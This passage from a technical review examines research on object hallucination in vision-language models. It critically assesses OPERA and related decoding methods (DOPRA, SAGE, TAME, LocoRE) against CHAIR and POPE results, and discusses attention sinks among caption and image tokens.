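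For Shikra, the penalty alone lowered the share of captions containing an error (CHAIR_S) from 50.4% to 41.8% but raised the share of mentioned objects that were wrong (CHAIR_I) from 13.3% to 13.9%. MiniGPT-4's CHAIR_I also rose, from 9.5% to 10.0%. CHAIR_I could rise while CHAIR_S fell if the errors were concentrated in fewer captions, or if the captions mentioned fewer objects overall. In the second case, the penalty would have made the models say less without making them more accurate. Adding the rollback brought CHAIR_I down to 12.1% for Shikra and 9.5% for MiniGPT-4.

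The next table shows CHAIR_S as Huang and colleagues varied the penalty weight or the number of candidate tokens per text, with the other settings at their defaults.

| Setting | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search without OPERA | 55.6 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| OPERA, default (penalty weight 1, 5 candidates) | 46.4 | 26.2 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 46.4 | 40.2 |
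| Penalty weight 0.5 | 46.2 | 27.6 | 46.4 | 35.6 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 46.0 | 27.2 | 47.6 | 39.2 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 45.4 | 26.4 | 46.4 | 35.4 |
| 2 candidates | 43.8 | 29.8 | 41.2 | 43.0 |
| 3 candidates | 46.4 | 30.0 | 43.8 | 39.4 |
| 8 candidates | 49.6 | 29.0 | 49.0 | 33.3 |
| 10 candidates | 51.4 | 30.4 | 48.0 | 34.4 |

Increasing the penalty weight a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10, barely changes the scores. Huang and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It is still odd, because if penalizing attention to summary tokens reduces hallucination, a much stronger penalty might be expected to reduce it more.

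One possible reason is that every weight in the table is already large enough for the penalty to have nearly its full effect. In the earlier example, the gap between the two continuations was 70 logits. A penalty weight of 0.1 shrinks it to 7, which still multiplies the odds by about 1,100, so the weaker penalty would usually pick the same winner. If so, the test would have needed much smaller weights, such as 0.001, to show a gradual effect. Another possible reason is that the exact penalty hardly matters and any similar disturbance to beam search would help. The published scores don't show which explanation is right.

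The number of candidates matters more, and its effect differs by model. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP hallucinate least with two candidates, and most of their gain over beam search is gone by ten. With eight, LLaVA-1.5 does slightly worse than beam search. Shikra improves up to eight candidates. Only Shikra's results fit the idea that columns cause hallucination, since a longer list of candidates should then help by offering more ways to avoid the column. Huang and colleagues suggest that a long list lets in words that do not fit the text, which is plausible if the penalty rules out a candidate even when the alternatives are improbable.

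Results are more sensitive to the scale factor than to the penalty weight. Raising the scale factor from 40 to 60 lowered Shikra's CHAIR_S from 45.4% to 33.8%. This makes sense because a scale factor 1.5 times as large multiplies a 15-row product by about 438, and it can change which column has the largest product and therefore when a rollback occurs. The penalty weight affects neither directly. LLaVA-1.5's scores show no steady trend. They were 46.9%, 47.8%, 44.6%, 47.5% and 44.5% as the factor rose from 40 to 60 in steps of five, which looks like noise of two or three points.

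Raising the rollback threshold from 5 to 25, which presumably made rollbacks rarer, steadily lowered InstructBLIP's CHAIR_S from 52.0% to 41.8%. Fewer rollbacks seemed to help this model, but turning them off altogether gave 48.2%, so the trend must reverse somewhere above 25. The same increase in threshold raised MiniGPT-4's CHAIR_S from 24.9% to 27.6% and hardly changed LLaVA-1.5's.

The scores at the default settings may slightly overstate how much OPERA helps. They are identical in the ablations and the main results, so Huang and colleagues seem to have compared settings on the same images they used for the main results. Of the 16 other settings they tried, 11 gave LLaVA-1.5 a worse CHAIR_S than greedy decoding's 45.0%. However, all 16 beat greedy decoding on CHAIR_I, and only one was worse than beam search on CHAIR_S. Some of the ablation scores, such as 33.3% for Shikra, are impossible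 with exactly 500 captions, so at least a few runs must have covered a different number.

### Does the model look at the image more?

OPERA's penalty contains no term for the image, although the method's claimed benefit is that the model stops neglecting the image. Two continuations that each give 0.05 of their attention to the full stop would get the same penalty even if one gave 0.30 to the image tokens and the other gave 0.02. A continuation that avoids the full stop may instead attend to other words in the caption, the prompt, or the first token of the sequence, which draws a lot of attention anyway.

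The released code might differ from the formulas here. Its documentation requires users to supply the positions of the first and last image tokens, which the formulas never use, so the decoding function may use image attention in a way that the paper leaves out. But Huang and colleagues do not report image attention with and without OPERA, so a lower CHAIR score shows that the captions improved but not that the model relied more on the image.

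Huang and colleagues noticed that OPERA slightly shortens captions and suggest that the missing text is the hallucinated part. That may be true, but CHAIR could also fall simply because captions end earlier, since errors are more common late in a caption. They also show that OPERA can stop a model from repeating a sentence endlessly, because repeated sentences produce regular columns and the rollback can then choose the token that ends the caption. The same mechanism could end an ordinary caption early.

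The OPERA paper's example captions for LLaVA-1.5 suggest another way the method could lower CHAIR scores. In a surfing picture, beam search added a few other people in the water, while OPERA mentioned the waves. At a street corner, beam search added two traffic lights, while OPERA mentioned the sky. OPERA also replaced several people and two benches with a building in a picture of a stop sign on a dock, and a few other people with a green field at a skate park. CHAIR counts people, traffic lights and benches, but waves, sky, buildings and fields are not among its 80 categories, so these replacements can only lower the score. These are selected examples, and the new captions may well be more accurate, but CHAIR doesn't penalize mentions of scenery whether or not the model relied more on the image.

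### Reruns by other groups

Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, reran OPERA on LLaVA-1.5-7B to compare it with their own method. They also ran DOPRA, a variant of OPERA that Wei and Zhang published in 2024. The table gives their results for both methods and for plain beam search. In the table, MME is the total score on questions about existence, number, position and colour.

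| Measure | Beam search | OPERA | DOPRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S (%) | 51.0 | 47.0 | 46.3 |
| CHAIR_I (%) | 15.2 | 14.6 | 13.8 |
| Recall of objects in captions (%) | 75.2 | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Average caption length | 102.2 | 95.3 | 96.1 |
| POPE F1 | 85.4 | 84.2 | 84.6 |
| POPE accuracy (%) | 84.0 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| MME total | 565.34 | 549.00 | 577.67 |

The rerun reproduced OPERA's gain on captions. Both beam search and OPERA scored more than two points worse on CHAIR_S than in the original experiments, but OPERA still beat beam search by 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 originally. Its improvement over beam search on CHAIR_I was 0.6 points, compared with 1.1 originally.

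OPERA's captions were also about 7% shorter than those from beam search, which might by itself account for the lower CHAIR_I. Removing the last 7% of object mentions would lower CHAIR_I from 15.2% to 14.6% if about 23% of the removed mentions were hallucinated. That rate is higher than the 17.92% that Han and colleagues found for the fourth sentence onwards, but it is not implausible for the very end of a caption. Shortening cannot explain the higher recall, however, because cutting text cannot add objects. OPERA's captions apparently named more of the objects that were in the images, which is the best evidence in either set of experiments that the method does something useful beyond making captions shorter.

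Outside captions, the results are mixed. POPE accuracy rose by 1.2 points and F1 fell by the same amount, which fits the view that OPERA does little for short answers. The MME total fell, mainly because the colour score dropped from 151.00 to 123.33. Huang and colleagues reported a small improvement on the full MME benchmark (from 1,504.3 with beam search to 1,515.4), so the two groups' results conflict on side effects.

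Zhang and colleagues do not include greedy decoding in this comparison, but elsewhere they list a LLaVA-1.5 baseline of 47.0% CHAIR_S and 13.8% CHAIR_I and say that LLaVA used greedy search. If the set-up was the same, greedy decoding tied with OPERA on CHAIR_S and beat it on CHAIR_I. However, the list may combine results from different sources, because its baselines for InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra exactly match the greedy scores of Huang and colleagues.

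Shukla and Kira compared OPERA with their own decoding method and reported a second set of OPERA scores for the four original models. Their scores, averaged over token limits of 256 and 512, are all within 1.0 point of the original CHAIR_S and 0.4 points of the original CHAIR_I, so OPERA's published scores seem reliable. The comparison leaves out greedy decoding and beam search, so it does not show how much OPERA improved on them.

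They also tested Qwen2-VL-7B, a 2024 model and the newest with a score in either rerun. With OPERA, its CHAIR_S was 23.7% and its CHAIR_I 7.1%, about half the values for LLaVA-1.5. Zhang and colleagues report 25.0% and 7.3% for Qwen2-VL without any method for reducing hallucination. The two papers may have used different images and settings, so the 1.3-point gap in CHAIR_S may not reflect any effect of OPERA. The figures do suggest that the newer model hallucinates much less to begin with, which leaves OPERA less to correct.

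The AMBER benchmark measures how many of an image's annotated objects a caption covers and how many objects it invents. OPERA's captions from LLaVA-1.5 covered 45.3% of the annotated objects, the lowest of the seven methods that Shukla and Kira compared, while the best method covered 57.2%. Their comparison has no row for beam search, so it doesn't show whether OPERA reduced coverage or the other methods increased it. The result is at least in tension with the higher recall in the rerun by Zhang and colleagues.

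Newer results may be scarce partly because OPERA takes extra work to set up on other models. The official evaluation scripts cover only the four original models, and the method comes as a modified copy of version 4.29.2 of the Transformers library. To use OPERA on another model, a user can install that copy or add the decoding function to their own copy of the library. Either way, they have to supply the positions of the image tokens.

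### DOPRA

Like OPERA, DOPRA starts from the idea that models rely too heavily on a few summary tokens. According to Zhang and colleagues, it changes the decoding by weighting the penalty and applying both the penalty and the reallocation in specific layers. Shukla and Kira similarly describe it as a refinement of OPERA.

The choice of layer may matter, because attention behaves differently at different depths. Shukla and Kira compared the image regions that object words attend to with the boxes that human annotators had drawn around those objects, and found the most overlap in the middle layers and less in the early and late ones. But they measured attention to the image, and the layers that best locate objects are not necessarily those where attention to a full stop does harm.

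In the rerun on LLaVA-1.5, DOPRA's CHAIR_S was 0.7 points lower than OPERA's, which would be three or four captions in a test of 500 images. Its CHAIR_I was 0.8 points lower, a larger improvement in relative terms. The two methods had nearly the same recall and caption length. DOPRA did better than OPERA on all four groups of MME questions, but its colour score of 133.00 was still well below plain beam search's 151.00.

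Xiaofeng Zhang is listed as an author of both DOPRA and *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, so the rerun is probably not an independent test of DOPRA. DOPRA's margin over OPERA on CHAIR_S is also smaller than the two- or three-point swings LLaVA-1.5 showed when Huang and colleagues varied OPERA's settings.

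## Do summary tokens cause hallucination or only mark where it starts?

A heavily attended full stop could appear shortly before a hallucinated object for two reasons. In the summary reading, which Huang and colleagues propose, the full stop holds an incomplete summary that causes errors in later tokens. In the boundary reading, the full stop is a nearly empty attention sink at the end of a clause, where the model is about to name something new. A model is most likely to invent an object when it names a new one, so errors would follow full stops even if the full stops did not cause them.

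### What each reading predicts

The obvious test is to mask the full stop by setting later tokens' attention weights on it to zero and scaling up their other weights to sum to 1. If the full stop causes hallucinations, they should become rarer, because later tokens would have to get their information from the image and the original words. If it only marks where they start, the model would still name a new object at that point and be about as likely to invent it.

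The result would be hard to interpret, though, because the rescaling also gives the image more weight, whatever the full stop contained. That alone might reduce hallucinations. Hallucinations might also rise if the model needs the sink to keep its other weights low.

The attention contribution should distinguish the two readings better. Under the summary reading, the full stop should pass on a lot of content, and that content should differ from caption to caption. Under the boundary reading, its contribution should be small or roughly the same in every caption. Sun and colleagues found a nearly constant contribution in LLaMA2-7B, which fits the boundary reading, but they measured sinks in a text-only model, and a full stop in the middle of a caption may behave differently.

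A researcher could also leave the weights alone and change only the content, by copying the internal vector of a full stop from a caption about a kitchen into a caption about a street. If the model then started mentioning ovens, the full stop would be carrying content that later tokens use. Researchers already use this technique, called activation patching, on text-only models. *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (2024) describes one such study, in which Pal and colleagues found that a single token's internal vector can predict tokens two or more steps ahead. The full stop might therefore hold a plan for the next sentence, a possibility that neither reading covers. In that case, changing it would change the next object even if it summarised nothing.

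The studies below approach the question less directly.

### What heavily attended tokens contain

In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the tokens that produce columnar attention patterns in the models' captions. In LLaVA-1.5, up to 73.5% of these sinks were tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation marks and articles. The sinks' middle-layer vectors were also much more similar to those of the image and prompt than other generated tokens' vectors were, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

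This result gives some support to the idea that these tokens summarize the input, since a token that did so would look like this. But massive activations could produce the same result. The vectors (100, 1, −1) and (100, −1, 1) have opposite signs in two of their three dimensions, yet their cosine similarity is above 0.999 because they share one large value. In LLaMA2-7B, only the starting token and the first full stop have massive activations, so this objection applies to LLaVA-1.5 only if many of the measured sinks were exceptions to that pattern.

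Wang and colleagues also found that the text after a sink matches the image less well than the text before it. They measured this with CLIPScore, which compares the CLIP network's vectors for a picture and a sentence. The reference answers in LLaVA-Instruct-150k, a dataset used to train LLaVA, Shikra and InstructBLIP, show a similar decline after the first few sentences. GPT-4 wrote those answers, and it tended to describe the picture first and then add summaries, small details and associations. A model trained on them would learn to do the same, and a sink could simply fall where the description ends. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that sinks also contribute to the decline by passing a partial and misleading summary to the text that follows.

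### Errors soon after punctuation

In an analysis of COCO and HalluBench, Shukla and Kira found that 88.4% of hallucination errors occurred within five tokens after a sink.

Their fixed list of sinks contains full stops, commas, colons, semicolons, question and exclamation marks, dashes, ellipses, and the words "and", "or", "but", "so" and "yet". The 88.4% would be the same even if none of these tokens received any attention. The list also overlaps only partly with the sinks that Wang and colleagues identified from attention maps. Those included articles, and in LLaVA-1.5 at least 26.5% of them were content words.

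Grammar alone puts many objects soon after the listed tokens. In "a fork, a knife and a spoon", both "knife" and "spoon" come two tokens after one. As with the ten-token window of Huang and colleagues, the figure should be compared with the same figure for correct objects, which Shukla and Kira do not report. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole figure. One of their example captions from LLaVA-1.5 has four listed tokens among about 33, and only a third of its tokens fall within five tokens after one. But correct objects might also cluster soon after listed tokens.

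### How SAGE checks the caption against the image

Shukla and Kira's SAGE uses the listed tokens as moments to check whether the model is looking at the right part of the picture:

1. When the model generates a listed token, SAGE takes the text written since the previous one and picks out the nouns, adjectives and compound nouns, such as "wooden dining table".
2. It reads how the listed token spreads its attention over the image tokens in the middle layers, using the head that attends most to the image. This gives a map of where the model is looking.
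3. For each extracted word, it makes another map with Grad-CAM, a technique that uses gradients to estimate which parts of the picture most affect the model's score for that word. It then merges these maps into one region.
4. It divides the area that the attention map and the gradient map share by the total area they cover.
5. If the result is above 0.5, it sharpens the model's attention to the image, so that the most attended parts get more. Otherwise it flattens that attention, so that other parts get a chance.

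Suppose the attention map covers 40 image tokens, the gradient map covers 30, and they share 20. The overlap is 20/(40 + 30 − 20) = 0.4, so SAGE flattens the attention.

SAGE sharpens or flattens attention by multiplying it by a constant. The method section and the appendix appear to swap the symbols for the two constants, but the values for LLaVA-1.5 are evidently 1.8 for sharpening and 0.6 for flattening. These values have the described effect if SAGE multiplies the raw scores before the softmax. For example, two image tokens with scores of 2 and 1 would split their shared weight 73% to 27%. Multiplying the scores by 1.8 makes the split 86% to 14%, and multiplying by 0.6 makes it 65% to 35%.

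SAGE can only influence what the model writes next, because it keeps the text it has just checked, which OPERA's rollback would delete. It also has no step that reduces attention to the listed token itself. So even a large improvement would not show that the model had been relying too much on full stops.

### What the ablations show about cause

Shukla and Kira compared SAGE with two variants, one that ran the check every ten tokens and one that kept the listed tokens as triggers but dropped the gradient map. The table gives CHAIR_S in per cent, averaged over limits of 256 and 512 tokens. Shukla and Kira do not report scores for the unmodified models, so the last column uses greedy decoding scores from Huang and colleagues for the first four models and from *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* for Qwen2-VL. Images and settings may differ between studies.

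| Model | SAGE | Check every ten tokens | No gradient map | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.3 | 39.4 | 47.4 | 45.0 |
| Shikra | 24.3 | 41.3 | 50.8 | 55.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 23.8 | 39.9 | 49.6 | 31.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 25.7 | 38.2 | 54.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.1 | 34.6 | 38.3 | 25.0 |

For LLaVA-1.5, checking at the listed tokens nearly halves CHAIR_S compared with checking every ten tokens. The timing matters, but that would be true under either explanation. If full stops carry a misleading summary, a check there comes just before later tokens use it. If full stops only mark clause boundaries, a check there comes just before the model names a new object, which is an equally good time to direct its attention to the image.

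The version that checks every ten tokens differs from SAGE in more than timing. It can stop between "dining" and "table", with only half a concept to look for, and it may run fewer checks, since about one token in eight in the example caption was a listed token. A more informative control would run the check only at listed tokens that attract little attention. If that worked as well as checking at listed tokens that attract a lot of attention, the attention sink would be irrelevant.

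Without the gradient map, LLaVA-1.5 does about as badly as the unmodified model, so intervening at punctuation is not enough by itself. But this version replaced the gradient map with an odd rule, which sharpened attention only if the attention map covered more than half of the image. The rule would have flattened attention that was focused on one small cup. The poor result may therefore be due more to this rule than to the loss of gradients.

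MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL apparently hallucinate more under both ablated versions of SAGE than with no intervention. Adjusting image attention at the wrong moment or by the wrong rule seems to make hallucination worse, and this accounts for part of the gap between SAGE and its ablations.

The 21.3% is also uncertain. In a separate test comparing settings, SAGE scored 29.7% on LLaVA-1.5 with the settings used for the 21.3% and a limit of 512 tokens. The 21.3% is an average over limits of 256 and 512 tokens, so the score at 256 would have to be 12.9%. LLaVA-1.5's captions are usually far shorter than 256 tokens, so both limits should produce nearly the same captions, and something else probably differed between the runs. Even 29.7% is well below the 39.4% for checks every ten tokens.

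### Attention that is too concentrated

In *Intervening Anchor Token*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that OPERA's penalty on summary tokens is unnecessary. They study anchor tokens, the few tokens through which most information flows, and define a token propagation probability, roughly the chance that a token passes its information on in an attention step. For both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, captions with hallucinations tended to have higher propagation probabilities than captions without them.

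They trace the concentration of attention to the matrices that produce queries and keys. Let $W$ be the product of the combined query-key matrix and the covariance matrix of the token vectors. Its eigenvalues describe how strongly it stretches different directions, and two sums over them matter:

$$\text{tr}(W) = \sum_i w_i, \qquad \text{tr}(W^2) = \sum_i w_i^2$$

Attention concentrates on a few positions when the sum of the eigenvalues is far from zero but the sum of their squares is small. For example, a thousand eigenvalues of 0.1 have a sum of 100 and a sum of squares of 10, so attention concentrates. If half of them were −0.1 instead, the sum of squares would still be 10 but the sum would be 0, and attention would spread evenly.

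The derivation assumes that token vectors are independent draws from one normal distribution. Words in a sentence and neighbouring patches of a picture are not independent, so the result only suggests what might happen in a real model.

Tang and colleagues think some concentration is useful because it stops tokens from becoming too similar, much as Barbero and colleagues argue for sinks in text-only models. They think concentration causes hallucination only when the eigenvalues become too spread out. Their method, TAME (Dynamic Token Propagation Mechanism), adjusts this spread during decoding without penalising any candidate word.

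TAME's success would not rule out summary tokens as a cause of hallucination, because the method still tries to stop anchor tokens from dominating. Many of these anchors are not summary tokens in OPERA's sense. In the deeper layers of LLaVA-1.5, the brightest columns that Tang and colleagues show are in the system text, which comes before the image and the caption. Their analysis compares whole captions, so it does not show whether a particular hallucinated object followed an anchor. Captions with an error are also longer on average, which could affect the comparison.

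### Hallucinated words depend less on earlier text

In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that hallucinated words depend less on the earlier caption than correct words do. We would expect the opposite if full stops misled later tokens. They multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, as the study of label words in text models had done, and averaged over heads. The result, which they call saliency, estimates how strongly an earlier token influences the next one.

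One study measured the saliency of the token immediately before each of about 12,000 generated tokens that human annotators had labelled as correct or hallucinated.

| Model | Mean saliency before correct tokens | Mean saliency before hallucinated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.472 | 0.193 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.664 | 0.355 |
| InternVL-7B | 0.508 | 0.224 |

Across the three models, 68% to 76% of tokens in the lowest tenth of the saliency scale were hallucinated, compared with 18% to 28% in the highest tenth. Even 18% is more than the share of hallucinated objects in a typical LLaVA-1.5 caption, so the sample probably contains unusually many errors and these rates would not apply to ordinary captions. In the example captions, the plain attention maps looked much the same for correct and hallucinated words.

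Zhang and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate when they lose track of their own text. The boundary reading offers a simpler explanation. A word that opens a new topic depends less on the previous word than one that completes a phrase, such as "of" after "in front". The correct group appears to include every kind of correct token, so it must contain many words that complete phrases. It would help to compare hallucinated objects with correct objects mentioned for the first time, at similar positions in the caption. One of their examples comes slightly closer to this comparison. In it, a hallucinated "few" in the third sentence had lower saliency than correct words in the first and fourth. They also show a hallucinated word with high saliency.

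They built two interventions on this finding. Saliency-Guided Rejection Sampling draws several candidates for the next token and rejects any whose saliency with respect to the earlier text is below 60% of the recent average. If every candidate fails, it takes the one with the highest saliency. Local Coherence Reinforcement (LocoRE) then increases the next token's attention to the most recent tokens, by 15% in LLaVA-1.5. OPERA pushes the model away from heavily attended caption tokens, while LocoRE strengthens attention to the latest tokens, including any full stop.

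The table gives the results that Zhang and colleagues list for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The beam search and OPERA rows are the same as in the TAME rerun described in the previous section. Feilong Tang is an author of both papers.

| Method | CHAIR_S (%) | Recall of objects (%) | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 51.0 | 75.2 | 102.2 |
| OPERA | 47.0 | 78.5 | 95.3 |
| TAME | 41.3 | 74.4 | 98.8 |
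| LocoRE | 38.4 | 75.4 | 98.2 |
| LocoRE and rejection sampling | 35.6 | 75.4 | 98.2 |

LocoRE's result is hard to reconcile with the summary reading. If attention to recent text, including full stops, made the model neglect the image, increasing that attention by 15% should have increased hallucination. Instead, CHAIR_S fell by 12.6 points with almost no change in recall. The benefit seems to have a limit. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the attention to recent words, with rejection sampling still on, CHAIR_S rose to 50.2% and CHAIR_I to 20.9%. But POPE accuracy also fell to 57.8%, not far above guessing, so such a large change may have damaged the model in general.

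LocoRE may strengthen attention to the user's question as well as to the caption. The published formula treats every token after the image as earlier output, and in LLaVA-1.5 the question comes after the image. This would explain why LocoRE alone raised the POPE F1 score from 85.4 to 86.9, even though a yes/no answer normally comes in the first word, before there is any output to attend to.

To test whether low saliency causes errors, Zhang and colleagues weakened it for correct tokens that had scored above 0.45. Cuts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% raised CHAIR_S from 35.6% to 37.9%, 42.1%, 47.8% and 56.0%. However, 35.6% is the score of their full method, and the unmodified model scored 48.0% in the same set of experiments. The first three cuts therefore only undo the method's gains, and only the largest makes the model worse than it was originally. Researchers calculate saliency from the model,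 but the model doesn't use it, so something else must have changed when they lowered it, and their description leaves unclear what that was. The experiment also concerns recent text in general and does not single out full stops.

### Images that induce sinks

Wang and colleagues intervened on sinks more directly by altering images so that models describing them would produce attention sinks. Across the six models they tested, hallucinated sentences increased by up to 10.90% and hallucinated words by up to 12.74%, with no loss in the general quality of the answers.

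This is evidence about cause because the researchers changed the sinks and observed the effect on errors. If sinks only marked where models tend to hallucinate, adding more of them should not have produced more hallucinations. Position in the caption, the usual confound, is also less of a problem here because the researchers compared altered images with ordinary ones, not early words with late ones.

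However, altering the images changed more inside the models than attention to a few tokens. An altered image may be harder for a model to interpret, which would probably lead it to hallucinate more objects with or without sinks. Separating the two effects would require images altered to the same degree in a way that induces no sinks. The researchers also induced these sinks deliberately, and a full stop in an ordinary caption may be a much weaker sink.

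Even a clean version of this experiment would not establish that misleading summaries cause hallucination. Inducing sinks could increase hallucination without any such summary, because an empty token can take attention away from the image if it draws enough weight.

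## Which image tokens absorb attention, and where do they come from?

Like full stops in a caption, some image patches draw heavy attention regardless of content. When LLaVA-1.5 processes the word "banana", some of its image attention goes to patches that do not show the banana, and these patches get heavy attention for every other word too. A measure of total image attention would include this share, although it is unrelated to the object.

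Researchers first noticed unusual tokens of this sort in vision transformers, the networks that usually serve as the visual encoder.

### Long vectors in the background

A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a token. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 cuts a 336 × 336 pixel picture into 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each token can attend to every other token, including later ones, unlike in a language model.

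Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that a few image tokens have far longer vectors than their neighbours. These high-norm tokens appear mainly in background areas with little information, such as a uniform wall or sky, and they leave bright specks in attention maps. They occur in networks trained with or without human labels.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses these patches for internal computation. A plain background patch mostly repeats what its neighbours contain, so overwriting it loses little information. Darcet and colleagues thought the network stores information about the whole image there, which *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes as a kind of global memory, similar to the registers that hold a computer processor's working values.

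*Vision Transformers Need Registers* adds spare tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any patch. The network trains with them in its input and can use them for the internal work it otherwise does in high-norm patches. These patches disappeared in all three networks tested, including OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Attention maps became smoother, and results improved on tasks that need a prediction for every part of the image. This is good evidence that the network needs space for some computation and uses background patches when it has no spare tokens. It does not show exactly what the network computes there.

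*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* shows a way to avoid retraining a large encoder, which takes a lot of compute. The paper traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons, called register neurons, that write very large values into particular tokens. Moving those values into one extra, untrained token while the network is running removes the long vectors from the patches. The modified network performed about as well as networks trained with registers.

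Studies don't agree on how long a vector must be to count as an outlier. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of vectors in each network as outliers. Every network has outliers under that rule, even one whose vectors all have similar lengths. For an encoder with 576 patches, it would select 11 or 12 per image on average. With a fixed cutoff, a network can have no outliers, but the cutoff has to be set separately for each encoder.

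### Image sinks in the language model

Kang and colleagues looked for a similar pattern after the image tokens enter the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found that text tokens attend strongly to certain image tokens that are irrelevant to them. Within a picture, the same patches drew this attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup", and whether it came from the user's question or the answer. The positions of these patches differed between pictures.

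This is partly expected, because an image token's key is the same for every later word. The remaining question is why some image tokens have keys that align with most queries.

The internal vectors gave a clue. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the irrelevant tokens have massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, where the first token of the sequence also has them. The relevant image tokens do not. Kang and colleagues turned this into a score for each token:

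$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \left| \frac{x_d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}} \right|$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $D$ is its number of dimensions, and $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of dimensions where the underlying language model has massive activations. The denominator is the root mean square of the vector's entries, which measures their typical size. The score is therefore how many times larger the extreme entry is than a typical one. An image token counts as an image sink if its score is at least 20.

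A threshold of 20 is high. LLaMA-2-7B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so a score of 20 means that one entry accounts for 20²/4,096, or about 10%, of the vector's squared length, compared with 0.02% for an entry of typical size. The highest possible score is 64, which occurs when all the other entries are zero.

Kang and colleagues plotted this score against attention weight for the image tokens in 100 questions from the MME benchmark. The high-attention tokens fell into two clearly separate groups, one with low scores and one with high scores. The score can therefore separate irrelevant high-attention patches from relevant ones without anyone checking what each patch shows.

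The definition does not mention attention, however, and some tokens with high scores receive little of it. Kang and colleagues ignore these on the grounds that tokens with low weights have little effect. Su and colleagues give a rule based on attention alone, under which a sink must receive many times the average total attention, for example 1,000 times. But in a sequence of 700 tokens, the weights sum to 700, so the average token receives a total of 1 and no token can receive more than 700. With a threshold of 1,000 times the average, the rule could not identify any sink in a typical LLaVA-1.5 prompt.

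To find out where image sinks fall, Kang and colleagues compared them with two collections of photographs in which people had outlined the objects.

| Tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B | In the background, Pascal-VOC (%) | In the background, COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image sinks | 90.5 | 93.7 |
| All image tokens | 82.9 | 90.5 |

Sinks favour the background, as high-norm patches in vision transformers do, but only modestly. On COCO, 6.3% of sinks fall on an outlined object, compared with 9.5% of all image tokens. Being in the background evidently does not by itself make a token a sink, since only a few background tokens become one.

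### Masking the sinks

Kang and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on these tokens. At each layer, they identified the image sinks and stopped text tokens from attending to them by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weights zero. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens in each layer.

On POPE's yes/no questions, masking the sinks had little effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance, while masking random tokens caused a significant drop. Kang and colleagues conclude that the sinks contribute almost nothing to the answers.

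The control matters because only a few of an image's 576 tokens are sinks. If masking a few random tokens did no harm either, the experiment would show only that the model can do without any small group of tokens. The size of the drop is hard to explain, because removing far more tokens did less damage in a later experiment. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, removed about 170 image tokens (30%) from the same model, chosen at random from those that carry image-specific meaning, and the F1 score on POPE fell only from 85.9 to 84.2.

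This may be because the random tokens differed from layer to layer, while a sink usually remains a sink in later layers. Kang and colleagues list this inconsistency as a limitation. They also warn that forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the measured effect may not be accurate.

The masking stopped text tokens from attending to the sinks, but other image tokens could still do so and pass on what they received. Fan and colleagues prevented this by deleting the sinks before the first layer of the language model. They could find the sinks by comparing each image token with the model's vocabulary, since one group was always closest to the word fragment "igh" and another to "jav". With both groups deleted, F1 on POPE was still 85.9, and accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations and visual illusions, went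 from 36.2% to 36.6%.

This supports the main half of the masking result, at least for short answers. Neither experiment measured captions, which give a model many more chances to invent an object. Fan and colleagues also found that the attention freed by deleting the sinks went to text sinks in the system prompt. So deleting an image sink does not by itself make the model attend more to the rest of the picture, which is what Kang and colleagues designed their redistribution method to do.

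### How much the sinks pass on

Kang and colleagues also measured the sinks' attention contribution in LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, averaged over all text tokens and all image sinks. It was significantly lower than the average for image tokens in general, even though sinks receive high attention weights. The sinks' transformed content must therefore be smaller than that of ordinary image tokens, as Gu and colleagues found for the first token in text-only models.

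The average may slightly understate how much the heavily attended sinks pass on, since it includes tokens with high scores but low weights. A small vector can also matter if it points in a direction that later layers use, so the low contribution and the masking test together are stronger evidence than either alone.

### Sinks from the encoder and from the language model

Kang and colleagues think image sinks more likely originate in the language model than in the vision encoder. The dimensions with massive activations are those of the underlying language model, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B the activations appear at layer 2, as they do for text sinks. Image sinks also resemble the high-norm patches in vision transformers, so the encoder could instead produce the unusual vectors, which the projector would pass on and the language model would attend to heavily. Kang and colleagues leave open how the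 language model selects particular image tokens.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, argue that there are two kinds of image sink. They also worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 300 images from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs:

- An encoder-born sink already has an extreme value when it leaves the encoder. In CLIP this is a value of at least 60 in dimension 650.
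- A language-model-born sink looks ordinary when it leaves the encoder and later reaches a value of at least 20 in dimension 2533 inside the language model.

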